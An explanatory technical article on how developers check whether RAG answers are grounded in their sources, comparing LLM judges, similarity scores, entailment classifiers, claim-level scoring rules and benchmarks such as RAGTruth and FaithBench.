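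The population of Paris is the sort of figure a model would repeat. If the model answers ten times from the two-sentence source, the population may appear in only three answers, and a developer could treat it as suspicious for that reason. But an answer that omits the population doesn't contradict one that includes it, so a test that looks only for disagreement wouldn't flag it. If all ten answers include the figure of 10 million, the repetition makes an unsupported claim look well established.

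### Asking a judge whether the answer is right

A developer can also ask a judge model whether the answer is correct. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured how well this works with a panel of three small judges that decided by majority vote. They took claims that Wikipedia supports and changed a number in some and a name in others. The judges saw each claim first alone and then with a trusted reference.

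| | Accurate claims accepted | Altered claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Changed numbers, claim alone | 58.1% | 42.7% |
| Changed numbers, with reference | 100% | 0% |
| Changed names, claim alone | 63.9% | 11.9% |
| Changed names, with reference | 100% | 0% |

The judges were much better at detecting wrong names than wrong numbers. That would make sense if their memory of who did something is more reliable than their memory of quantities and years. If 5% of claims had altered numbers, 3.7% of the claims accepted by the panel without a reference would still have them, and the panel would also reject 42% of the accurate claims.

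Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. All three accepted 15.9% of the changed numbers that GPT-4o, as a separate check, could recognise as wrong, about three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Larger judges didn't help either. Without evidence, a panel of models with 27 to 72 billion parameters accepted 23% of 190 false scientific claims, and the small panel accepted 21%.

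The perfect scores with a reference are a best case, because each altered claim differed from an accurate one by a single detail and the reference directly contradicted it. The scores without a reference may also overstate how well a judge can check groundedness, because every altered claim was false. A judge that can't see the source has no basis for rejecting a true detail that the source doesn't contain.

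Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) ran a similar comparison in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. They used LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark compiled by the MiniCheck team, in which people have labelled whether a source supports each claim. The most expensive of their three judges cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. The judges' balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, where guessing would score 0.5. Showing a judge the source therefore made far more difference than using a more expensive judge.

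One of their examples shows that an answer can look careful and still be wrong. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system answered that the passages it had retrieved didn't give the cost. A judge that saw only the answer checked it three times and found no error. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

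Other text can't replace the source. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a correct reference summary of a news article instead of the article itself, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.552, slightly lower than when it had neither. A summary leaves out most of an article, so a judge can't use it to check whether the article supports a detail in another summary. Plausible but wrong documents were worse, raising the number of false alarms per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

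### Similarity to the source

Similarity scores compare the answer with its source. The oldest kind counts shared words. Newer ones turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how close the two embeddings are. Both kinds give a low score to an answer about the wrong subject, but they can give a very high score to an answer with one wrong detail.

Suppose the source reads, "The city had 2,103,778 inhabitants on 1 January 2023." An answer that swaps two digits, giving 2,130,778, shares eight of its nine words with the source. Another answer, "About 2.1 million people lived in Paris at the start of 2023", shares only "the" and "2023", although the source supports it if "the city" is Paris. The wrong answer therefore scores higher on word overlap. Embeddings handle the rewording better, but sentences that differ by one digit also have very similar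 embeddings.

Mehta, Ojo and Curry, in *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system*, tested whether such scores could separate harmless rewording from changes in meaning. On changed numbers, word overlap and embedding similarity both had an AUROC of 0.111. A score that far below 0.5 means they usually ranked the wrong answers above the right ones. A groundedness check by a language model scored 0.854 on changed numbers but only 0.542 on negation. The test had only 500 synthetic answers, spread over nine conditions, and measured similarity to a reference answer instead of a source. The exact figures mean little, but similarity scores have the same weakness when the answer is compared with a source.

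Testing on artificial errors can hide the problem. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) reports that embedding methods caught 94% of synthetic hallucinations with no false alarms. On three collections of model-generated text, the false-alarm rates were 50%, 88% and 100%. At 100%, the method flags every sound answer and is useless as a filter. The 88% rate was for RAGTruth, the closest of the three to ordinary retrieval-augmented generation.

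### Judges that read the source and still use their memory

A judge that has the source can still decide without relying on it. *INTEGROUND* (Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing some of the evidence. Its 1,625 claims each needed several pieces of evidence. The judges saw all the necessary evidence, all of it plus distractions, only part of it, or a mostly irrelevant selection. The prompt told them to decide "based solely on a set of evidence".

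One claim is that the northern hemisphere will have the most sunlight in summer. Its full evidence includes the statement that a place has the most sunlight when it is in summer. Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3 Sonnet still judged that the evidence supported the claim when the only statement left was that the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of the earth. Claude 3 Sonnet also accepted the claim based on three statements about the meanings of words such as "sunshine".

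GPT-4o accepted 66% of school science claims like this one when the evidence was incomplete, and Claude 3 Sonnet accepted 83%. GPT-4o did much better on the other three datasets, which cover more specific facts about people, films and events, accepting between 15% and 25%. Adding irrelevant evidence had little effect on any of the judges, so the problem was missing evidence, as in the example of the population of Paris.

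Cheng and colleagues conclude that the judges fill gaps from memory. The pattern fits that explanation, since a model is more likely to have learned school science than the cast of a particular film. But every claim in the test was true, so the experiment can't fully separate memory from general leniency. Some of the missing evidence was also trivial. One of the required statements in the sunlight example is that a hemisphere of the earth is a kind of place, which an ordinary reader would assume without noticing. A judge that does the same is arguably applying the everyday standard of entailment correctly.

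*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) offers cleaner evidence that memory plays a part. For 300 claims, it replaced the relevant evidence with passages written for other claims, so the judges should nearly always have declined to decide. A judge with 9 billion parameters reached a verdict on 43 claims, and one with 27 billion on 21. Those verdicts matched the benchmark's label 63% and 81% of the time. Random guesses among "supported", "refuted" and "conflicting" would match at most about a third of the time on average, which suggests that the judges had memorized some of the answers.

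Memory can also make a judge reject a claim that the source supports. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Judging Against the Reference*, using answer grading, where a judge compares an answer with a short reference. They replaced the correct reference with a wrong one and asked 13 judges to grade answers against it. For one question about a goalkeeper, they changed the reference from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. The judge should then accept an answer that names Joyce John II and reject one that names Buffon.

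GPT-4o's accuracy at grading answers to science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the references were randomly swapped, which is no better than guessing. With plausible wrong references, it fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. In most of the errors, the judge rejected an answer that matched the reference. The drop almost disappeared when the swapped reference agreed with the judge's beliefs, so the judges could follow the grading instructions, and the errors came from conflicts between their beliefs and the reference. Drops were also smaller on facts that change quickly, about which a model's beliefs are less settled.

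The judges varied widely in how much they showed this weakness, though Lee and colleagues describe it as common to all of them. GPT-5 never lost more than 3 points. On one set of general-knowledge questions with random swaps, Qwen-3-30B lost 29 points, and a version that reasons before answering lost 7. Larger models weren't reliably better, so training and reasoning seem to matter more than size.

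Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, report a similar failure in a much smaller test of answer grading. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less closely than the humans agreed with each other, scoring 0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one example, an altered passage recommends treating a toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question asks whether home treatment is possible, and the reference answer is "yes". GPT-4o acknowledged that the answer said so, but marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. The objection is medically sound, but the answer should have been marked correct because it matched the reference.

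In an updated version of their paper, Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, but only on answering questions. Told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower when the passage contained an implausible claim that contradicted what it had learned in training than when the two were consistent. In one such passage, a dance party caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. Sun and colleagues suggest that newer models may therefore be worse judges, but they didn't measure that, and GPT-5's results in Lee and colleagues' study suggest the opposite.

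Of these studies, only Cheng and colleagues' and the one that withheld evidence test groundedness directly. Lee and colleagues say that their results may not apply to summarisation or fact verification. Metales and Grabenheinrich's study is a little closer to a source check, because its judges saw a claim and sometimes a trusted sentence supporting it. The judges still rejected some updated claims that the sentence confirmed. However, the prompt asked whether the claim was true, which makes it somewhat reasonable for a judge to answer from memory.

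### Telling a judge to ignore what it knows

Cheng and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, a firmer instruction, by comparing their basic prompt with two longer ones. The basic prompt already restricted GPT-4o to the evidence. One of the longer prompts gave it a checklist that included whether the evidence was complete, and the other told it to work step by step and list what was missing. The table also includes one of their entailment classifiers. WiCE is a collection of claims from Wikipedia.

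| Checker | Science: complete evidence accepted | Science: incomplete evidence rejected | WiCE: complete evidence accepted | WiCE: incomplete evidence rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 97.4% | 34.4% | 68.4% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o, checklist | 88.2% | 62.9% | 49.8% | 96.8% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 88.8% | 57.4% | 53.0% | 90.9% |
| Entailment classifier | 87.1% | 79.4% | 54.7% | 96.1% |

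On science claims, the checklist nearly doubled the share of incomplete evidence that GPT-4o rejected, but accuracy on complete evidence fell by nine points. On WiCE, GPT-4o with the checklist rejected half of the claims that had full support. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

In Lee and colleagues' answer-grading test, stronger instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop on science questions from 49 points to 34 with random reference swaps, but only from 22 to 20 with plausible ones. Step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 66 points with random swaps and reduced it to 18 with plausible ones. Reasoning step by step about an absurd reference may lead a judge not to follow it.

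*Verifiable by Construction*, a 2026 study of medical answers that quote clinical guidelines, uses a much more detailed judge prompt. It tells the judge to accept only the quoted passage as evidence, to use the user's question for context but never as support, and to choose the less favourable verdict when two verdicts are equally well supported. The rule about the question prevents the judge from accepting a claim just because the user stated it. If a user asks, "Why does Paris have 10 million people?", the judge sees the figure in the question, but it still isn't in the source. These rules are sensible, but without a comparison against a plainer prompt, we don't know how much they help.

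### Requiring a quotation

If a source has no sentence about the population of Paris, a judge that must quote its evidence can't cite one, but it can still quote something else. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, some verdicts had to pass an auditor, a second model role that certified a finding only if it had an admissible quotation. With the relevant evidence withheld, adding this requirement changed the number of claims decided from 43 to 38 with the smaller model and from 21 to 25 with the larger one. The quotations were real, but they came from passages the study had taken from the evidence for other claims. The auditors rejected about nine in ten of the findings put to them, so the requirement blocked a lot of bad evidence but didn't make the final result much better.

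Finding the right sentence doesn't guarantee the right verdict either. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) had judges list the evidence for and against a claim before deciding. When the evidence was mixed and a judge wrongly took one side, its list usually included evidence for the other (18 of 27 such verdicts by GPT-5.6 Terra and 23 of 33 by Claude Sonnet 5). The test concerned conflicting evidence rather than memory, but here too the judges wrote down evidence and then didn't act on it.

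Sun and colleagues' results suggest where that gap comes from. Contradicting a model's beliefs had little effect on how well it copied a sentence from a passage, but a clear effect on how well it used the passage to answer a question. If judging a claim is like answering a question in this respect, the model's quotation will be more reliable than the verdict that follows it, so a person or a separate program should compare the quotation with the claim.

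To catch added details, a judge should have to quote the source for every "supported" verdict, so that a claim without a quotation fails by default. Kumar and colleagues instead numbered the source's sentences and required a citation for every complaint. This cut false alarms by about 14%, but a judge can't cite a sentence to show that the source contains nothing about the population.

### Using an entailment classifier

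In Cheng and colleagues' study, entailment classifiers were better than GPT-4o at rejecting incomplete evidence. On science claims, the classifier in the table accepted about as much complete evidence as GPT-4o with the checklist and rejected far more incomplete evidence. On WiCE, the two were close. The classifier still accepted a fifth of the science claims with incomplete evidence, though. Classifiers also learn from text, so they can pick up which statements tend to be true.

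Combining the two methods mostly replaced misses with false alarms. When Cheng and colleagues added the classifier's verdict to the judges' prompts, the judges rejected more of the incomplete evidence, but they rejected more of the complete evidence too.

Kumar and colleagues had better results with a small classifier that linked each claim to its evidence. It found 92.7% of the errors in text written from a source, compared with 91.5% for a judge model, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On news summaries, which reword their source heavily, its balanced accuracy was 0.522, close to guessing. A classifier is therefore a reasonable second check only where answers stay close to the source's wording.

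### Testing with altered sources

Developers can find out how far a particular checker relies on memory by changing the source so that memory gives the wrong verdict:

| Source | Claim | Correct verdict | Likely verdict from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lyon is the capital of France." | Lyon is the capital of France. | Supported | Contradicted |
| "Lyon is the capital of France." | Paris is the capital of France. | Contradicted | Supported |
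| "Paris is the capital of France." | Paris lies on the Seine. | Not mentioned | Supported |

The first two rows use a false source, as Lee and colleagues did with their references. The third deletes a sentence from a true source, as Cheng and colleagues did. This is closer to the case where an answer adds a detail. A checker could pass the first two rows and fail the third, because an obvious conflict may prompt it to follow the source, and there is no such conflict when a familiar fact is simply missing.

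Random swaps in the source hurt GPT-4o's performance far more than plausible ones, so a test full of absurd sources will exaggerate the trouble a checker has with ordinary documents. Changing a population to last decade's figure, or a refund period from 30 days to 17, is more realistic.

Testing judges with altered sources measures the problem but doesn't fix it. Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on examples where the reference contradicts the model's prior knowledge, but they didn't try it. MiniCheck's training data already uses a related idea by pairing the same claim with complete and incomplete evidence.

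## Turning claim verdicts into a judgement on the answer

Checking the Paris answer gives three verdicts. The source supports the claims about the capital and the river, but it doesn't mention a population of 10 million. A program usually needs a single result, because it has to show the answer to the user, withhold it or send it back for repair. One common rule scores the answer by the share of claims the source supports, here two out of three. A stricter rule fails any answer with an unsupported claim.

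### The share of supported claims

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, introduced a testing toolkit, RAGAS, whose faithfulness score is this share:

score = supported claims / all claims

The method uses two prompts. With the first, a model turns each sentence of the answer into one or more statements. With the second, the model receives the source and the full list of statements, and gives a short explanation and a yes or no for each. The score is the share of statements that get a yes. The Paris answer scores 0.67, and an answer with 20 statements, of which only an invented figure is unsupported, scores 0.95.

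To test the score, Es and colleagues chose 50 Wikipedia pages about events too recent for ChatGPT to have learned about. ChatGPT answered a question about each page twice, once with the page's introduction and once without it. Two people decided which answer in each pair was more faithful to the page, and that answer had the higher RAGAS score 95% of the time. When ChatGPT simply rated each answer from 0 to 10, its ratings matched the human choice 72% of the time. This result supports checking statements separately, but the pairs were easy to tell apart because one answer in each was written without the source. The test doesn't show whether the score can separate an answer with one invented detail from an answer with none.

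The score also depends on what else the answer contains. If the model adds ten more supported facts about Paris, the score rises from 0.67 to 0.92, even though the invented population is still there. Splitting the supported parts of the same answer into smaller claims also raises the score. The answer "I don't know" contains no claims, so the formula divides zero by zero and the developer needs a separate rule for refusals.

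Averaging scores over many answers also hides how the unsupported claims are distributed. A mean of 0.95 over 100 answers of 20 claims each could mean that every answer has one unsupported claim, or that five answers are entirely unsupported. Developers can distinguish these cases by also reporting the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim, which would be 100% in the first case and 5% in the second.

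Tools that use the same fraction can count different things. DeepEval's *Faithfulness*, a manual page for another testing toolkit, defines a claim as "truthful" if it does not contradict the source. Nothing in the two Paris sentences contradicts a population of 10 million, so the answer scores a perfect 1 under that definition. But the same page later gives the opposite rule, that a true statement missing from the source counts as unfaithful. Testing the tool on an answer with a detail missing from the source would show which rule it applies before anyone relies on the score.

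*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) shows how far the contradiction rule can mislead. Answers written from retrieved passages scored between 0.893 and 0.902 on DeepEval's measure, while answers written with no source scored 0.978 because they had nothing to contradict. The paper calls this a measurement artefact and recommends reading the score alongside a measure of relevance. However, an invented answer that stays on topic would do well on both.

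### What the strict rule costs

Under the strict rule, the Paris answer and the 20-claim answer both fail. Zhang and colleagues used this rule as their standard when they asked whether human reviewers give partial credit. It has no trouble with padding, but every extra claim gives the checker another chance to raise a false alarm. If a checker wrongly flags a share *f* of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, a flawless answer with *n* claims fails with probability

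1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With *f* at 3% and 20 claims, this is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. The table gives the share of flawless answers that fail for other lengths and error rates:

| Claims in the answer | 1% of supported claims flagged | 3% flagged | 5% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 9% | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 46% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 78% | 92% |

To fail no more than 5% of flawless 20-claim answers, a checker could wrongly flag only about one supported claim in 390.

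The checker's mistakes are not fully independent. If the passage search misses a paragraph, every claim that depends on it may fail, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer answers. The share of flawless answers with a false alarm is then lower than the formula gives. A developer can measure this share by running the checker on answers that people have carefully confirmed to be flawless.

The strict rule, which fails an answer if any claim is flagged, removes many bad answers. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers contain one invented detail, every answer has 20 claims, and the checker catches 80% of invented details and wrongly flags 3% of supported claims. The rule fails 178 of the 200 flawed answers, some of them only because of a false alarm on another claim. About 5% of the answers that pass are flawed, compared with 20% before checking. But the rule also fails 365 of the 800 flawless answers,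 which make up about two-thirds of all the answers it rejects.

### Thresholds, weights and human review

A pass mark between the two rules treats short and long answers differently. With a pass mark of 0.9, a three-claim answer needs all three claims supported, while a 20-claim answer can pass with two unsupported claims. DeepEval's default pass mark is 0.5, so it would pass the Paris answer even if it counted the population as unsupported. Its strict mode raises the pass mark to 1.

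Allowing a fixed number of flags avoids the problem with length. If a 20-claim answer fails only when the checker flags two or more claims, the share of flawless answers that fail drops from 46% to 12%. But any answer with a single invented detail can then pass, including the one about Paris. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026), a report on testing language-model applications, offers its thresholds only as starting points and advises teams to adjust them to the field's risks, traffic volume and the failures they see in use.

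Another option is to weight claims by the harm an error would do. If *w* is a claim's weight and *v* is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other, the score becomes

weighted score = Σ *wv* / Σ *w*

An answer about a medicine might make four claims, including the dose and the approval date. If all claims count equally, any one unsupported claim lowers the score to 0.75. If the dose has a weight of 10 and the others each have a weight of 1, an unsupported dose lowers the score to 0.23, while an unsupported approval date lowers it only to 0.92. However, somebody has to choose the weights, and an answer with enough harmless supported claims can still score well when a dangerous claim is unsupported.

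A simpler option is to apply the strict rule only to claims that could do serious harm if wrong, such as doses, prices and deadlines. If four of an answer's 20 claims are of this kind, the rule fails 11% of flawless answers at a 3% false-alarm rate, instead of 46%.

A developer can also send flagged claims to a person instead of failing the answer. In the example with 1,000 answers, the checker flags 754 of the 20,000 claims. Of these, 160 are inventions and 594 are false alarms. The reviewer reads fewer than 4% of the claims, and no flawless answer has to fail. But the reviewer never sees the other 40 inventions, and may get used to dismissing flags because nearly four in five are false alarms.

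Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, divided the work this way when they labelled claims as true or false. A version of GPT-4o with web search labelled 1,782 claims from one model's answers, and people rechecked only the 359 that it had called false or unverifiable. Their corrections raised the accuracy of the labels from 78% to 91%. Many of the remaining errors were probably among the claims that GPT-4o had called true, since about one in ten of those unchecked labels was wrong.

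### Unsupported details that are true

Unsupported claims have counted as errors so far, but researchers disagree about whether a checker should penalise the ones that are true. For example, the answer might have added that more than 10 million people live in the Paris urban area, which Insee's count confirms but the source does not support.

Commey thinks it should, and calls such additions "correct but unsupported". In one of the report's examples, a user asks about the side effects of aspirin. The answer repeats those listed in the source and adds that aspirin helps prevent heart attacks in some patients. That is true, but the source doesn't mention it, so the answer scores 75%. Commey objects that users can't check the addition against the sources they were given, that the model's memory will sometimes be wrong, and that a system built to give traceable answers has failed if it adds claims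 like this.

Another of Commey's examples shows why the model's memory is a concern. A user asks whether a software company's Business plan includes single sign-on. The retrieved text lists only shared workspaces and priority support, but the model answers yes. As in the aspirin answer, the model has added a claim that isn't in the retrieved text, and a user who sees only the two answers can't tell which addition is safe.

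Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, show the tracing problem on a large scale. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the start-up Oumi, working for the *New York Times*, analysed 4,326 searches. Accuracy rose from 85% with the Gemini 2 model to 91% with Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that users could not verify from the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both correct and verifiable therefore fell from about 54% to 40%.

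Oumi used GPT-5 to judge whether each overview was correct, and its own checker to compare every sentence with the cited pages. The Miami Herald describes the unverifiable answers as ones whose links did not "completely support" them. That sounds like the strict rule, so a single unsupported sentence could have made an answer count as unverifiable. Google said the study has "serious holes".

The argument for tolerating true additions predates chatbots. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, argue that some of them help the reader. In one example, a BBC article about asylum seekers has only "Mr Juncker", while the summary has "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which is more useful to a reader who doesn't follow European politics. Maynez and colleagues had similarly accepted additions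 that are true and improve the summary a year earlier, though they noted that the field had no consensus.

Cao and colleagues labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar details in 800 summaries by BART, an early language model. The model had added 862 of these from outside the article, of which 441 were true and 421 were false or impossible to confirm. The researchers rightly present this as evidence that many hallucinations are factual, but it also means that a reader who trusted an added detail would have been right only about half the time. Newer models recall facts more reliably, so their additions are probably true more often, but a reader still can't tell which ones are.

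### Estimating truth instead of support

Fadeeva and colleagues argue that "hallucination" should mean a false statement, and that calling a true one a hallucination mislabels it. Their method, FRANQ, uses a support check as one step in estimating whether a claim is true:

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true, if supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true, if unsupported)

For long answers, FRANQ fills in the parts as follows:

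1. AlignScore, a small checker, estimates the probability that the retrieved passages support the claim.
2. For the case where they do, FRANQ uses the probability that the answering model gave to the claim's words with the passages in front of it.
3. For the case where they don't, it removes the passages and measures how likely the model finds the same words from memory alone.
4. It adjusts the scores from steps 2 and 3 using a few hundred labelled claims, so that they behave more like real probabilities.

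Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance that the source supports the Paris population claim is 0.05, and that the chance that the claim is true is 0.95 if the source supports it and 0.8 if not. FRANQ's estimate is then 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.8, or about 0.81, so the claim would probably pass. FRANQ deliberately uses the model's memory, which a groundedness check is meant to exclude.

The researchers tested this on long answers to 76 questions from four small models, each working from three Wikipedia passages. About 90% of the claims were true, but the passages supported only 35% to 45% of them. For one model, Llama 3B, the totals imply that at least 85% of the unsupported claims were true. Mostly accurate answers would therefore have received low groundedness scores. But the researchers had instructed the models to take equal numbers of claims from the passages and from their own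 knowledge. The figures show that many true claims can lack support in the source, but not how often this would happen in a system instructed to use only its source.

FRANQ was better than a support check at finding false claims, though neither did well. They were scored by PR-AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and here about 0.06 for a random one, because only about 6% of the claims were false. On Llama 3B's long answers, the main version of FRANQ scored 0.140, while AlignScore, the support check, scored 0.075 on its own. On Llama 8B's long answers, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty scored 0.102, higher than FRANQ's 0.081. On Llama 3B's short answers, FRANQ and the best alternative were practically tied, at 0.631 and 0.629.

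Among Llama 3B's unsupported claims, the memory score from step 3 separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.667, where 0.5 is guessing. The same score did far worse than guessing at finding claims that the passages didn't support, with an AUROC of 0.273. This means the model tended to be more confident, from memory, in what it had added than in what it had taken from the passages.

### What the system was told to do

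Much of this disagreement comes from studying systems with different instructions. Commey recommends telling the model to answer "using ONLY the provided sources" and to admit when they don't contain the answer. A model that adds a true claim from elsewhere has then broken its instructions. Fadeeva and colleagues' prompt asked for half of the answer to come from memory, so penalising the model for using it would make no sense. A news summary falls in between, and its publisher has to decide whether readers should get background that the article lacks.

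Instructions set the standard for judging an answer, but the model may not follow them. In Commey's experiments, adding generic rules to the user's prompt reduced the number of source-based tests a small Qwen model passed from 26 to 9 out of 30. A developer who wants background information in answers can have the system retrieve a second source for it. The background claims are then supported, and the user can trace them.

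Many developers would still want to exempt common knowledge, since it seems pedantic to flag "Paris is in Europe" because a two-sentence source doesn't include it. *FaithBench*, a benchmark of model-written summaries, has separate "benign" and "questionable" labels for unsupported content that people may not mind. But letting a judge model decide what counts as common knowledge is risky, because it has to compare the claim with what it learned in training, which is the plausibility test again. A judge trained on thousands of texts about Paris that give the figure of 10 million could easily exempt it.

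Familiar facts also go out of date. Juncker left office in 2019, and a model trained before then could still give him his old title when summarizing a later article.

A safer exemption is a short written list that the judge can't extend. It might cover definitions, unit conversions and basic geography, and exclude all numbers, dates, job titles and causes. The list would allow "Paris is in Europe" but not the city's population. It would also exclude helpful additions such as the title "European Commission President", and a news publisher might find that too strict.

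### Labelling origin and correctness separately

A developer can record both whether the source supports a claim and whether the claim is true. The benchmark in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, September 2026) does this for questions about city neighbourhoods. A program finds the streets a person can reach on foot from a chosen point, then compiles a brief with the number of residents, buildings, restaurants and so on. The model uses the brief to answer three questions, the last of which contains a false premise. Perez ran 16 configurations of small open models ten times each on places in Chicago, Paris and Hanoi.

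Each claim gets a label for where it came from and whether it is right. The examples below are from an answer that Perez made up about central Paris, and the counts are totals over all the models and cities:

| Origin and correctness | Example | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the brief, right | "8,440 residents" | 14,531 | 65.8% |
| From the brief, wrong | "over 90 restaurants" (the brief lists 79) | 3,470 | 15.7% |
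| From outside, right or defensible | "one of the liveliest corners of the Marais" | 2,987 | 13.5% |
| From outside, wrong or unverifiable | "three metro stations" within easy reach | 1,107 | 5.0% |

A perfect groundedness check would flag every claim outside the top row, about a third of the total, but 39% of those claims were right or defensible. The instructions allowed outside knowledge on points the brief didn't cover, so many of these were legitimate. About three in four errors came from misreading the brief rather than adding to it.

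The safety of the additions depended heavily on the model. Gemma 4 12B, without its reasoning mode, made 82 claims from outside the brief, of which 81 were right or defensible. Llama 3.2 1B made 619, of which only 315 were right or defensible. A developer might reasonably tolerate additions from Gemma but not from Llama. The planted premises account for many of the wrong additions, so the error rates would probably be lower with ordinary questions.

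The labels came from Claude Fable 5.1, which matched a human annotator on 85% of a sample of 2,203 claims. They disagreed most often about whether a claim came from the brief. For example, the human labelled "convenience stores offer limited fresh produce" as following from the brief, and the model labelled it as coming from outside. The model had no web search, so it labelled outside claims right or wrong without looking them up. The metro example got its label because the brief doesn't mention transport, and nobody checked the number of stations. The right and wrong labels on outside claims therefore partly reflect the model's estimate of what is plausible.

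Perez has no label for a false claim that the brief supports. When the brief is wrong, the benchmark still treats it as correct.

### Supported claims that are false

A support check can't detect an error in the source itself. Fadeeva and colleagues showed this by having GPT-4o rewrite half of the retrieved passages with plausible mistakes, such as changed dates, people and places. They then measured how much the accuracy of the remaining answers improved when they discarded those each method rated least reliable, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random. AlignScore scored −0.03, compared with 0.23 when the researchers instead replaced half of the passages with irrelevant ones.

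FRANQ scored 0.48 with the altered passages, after the researchers changed it to consult the model's memory for supported claims too. Memory alone scored 0.41, so it probably accounts for most of FRANQ's score. This is encouraging for general-knowledge questions, which the test used, but consulting memory wouldn't help with a company's refund policy that the model has never seen. The model's memory may also be out of date, so when it disagrees with the source, someone should check the source's date and author, but the program shouldn't overrule the source.

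A source can also be accurate but incomplete. In an example from DeepEval's manual, a customer asks what happens if a pair of shoes doesn't fit, and the generated answer is that the shop offers a 30-day full refund. The source includes the same offer, so the answer is fully supported. Suppose the shop has another page that excludes sale items from refunds, and the retriever missed it. The answer would still get a perfect score but would be false for anyone who bought the shoes in a sale, an error that only better retrieval can fix.

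Missing information is especially risky when an answer treats it as evidence. Perez's brief for Chicago lists 119 shops and other places but no supermarket, and the benchmark's expected conclusion is that there isn't one within walking distance. The list comes from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers edit, so a supermarket may be missing. "OpenStreetMap shows no supermarket within 800 metres on foot" is a safer claim, because it stays true even if the map has a gap. Dates also help. "Insee counted 2,187,526 inhabitants in 2017" remains true after the population changes, and the reader can see how old the figure is.

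## How accurate the checks are, and how often models add unsupported details

A checker can miss an unsupported claim or wrongly flag a supported one, and plain accuracy summarizes these two kinds of error poorly. If 5% of answers are flawed, a program that passes every answer is right 95% of the time but catches none of the flawed ones. Researchers therefore usually report balanced accuracy, which gives flawed and sound answers equal weight and scores that program at 50%.

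Balanced accuracy still doesn't show which error is more common, so a developer choosing between checkers needs both error rates. A checker that misses 5% of flawed answers and wrongly flags 35% of sound ones scores 80%. A checker that misses 35% and wrongly flags 5% also scores 80%. Suppose each checks 1,000 answers, of which 50 are flawed. The first catches about 48 of them and raises over 330 false alarms, while the second catches about 33 and raises about 48 false alarms.

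### What the test sets contain

Several of the checkers described so far were tested on RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked the unsupported words. Six models wrote the answers, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, list its three tasks: summarising articles, answering questions from passages, and describing a business from structured Yelp records. Researchers can use the marks to test whether a checker finds the right words as well as whether it flags the right answers. Yu and colleagues found that the marks are incomplete when they relabelled the collection.

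LLM-AggreFact, the MiniCheck team's benchmark, tests a checker on one statement and one document at a time, so it measures only the comparison with the source. A checker that scores 80% there can do much worse on whole answers, because each statement is another chance for a false alarm.

The hardest of the three is a set of 750 summaries that Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, built from 75 short passages, each summarised by ten models. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in this kind of error, marked every suspect stretch of text and gave it one of three labels:

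- *Unwanted* means that the passage contradicts the text, or that the text is neither supported nor true.
- *Benign* means that the text is clearly unsupported, but that world knowledge, common sense or reasoning backs it and a reader would accept it.
- *Questionable* means that people could reasonably disagree about whether it is an error.

A summary with no marks is *consistent*. These labels mix whether the source supports a claim with whether the claim is true, so an annotator could label the Paris population *benign* or *unwanted*, depending on which boundary they had in mind.

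Annotators agreed fairly well on the clear cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.749 when Bao and colleagues counted only summaries labeled consistent or unwanted. It fell to 0.679 when they included benign as a third category, and to 0.582 when the third category was questionable and benign counted as consistent. These scores come from after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. In the first round, when they worked alone, agreement could be as low as 0.

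### Why detectors score so badly on FaithBench

Bao and colleagues tested how well checkers could separate unwanted and questionable summaries from benign and consistent ones. The RAGAS method with GPT-4o as the judge did best, with a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. GPT-4o scored 56.2% when it judged whole summaries with a simple prompt, and 52.2% with a prompt that made it reason first. The three versions of MiniCheck scored between 50.1% and 55.2%.

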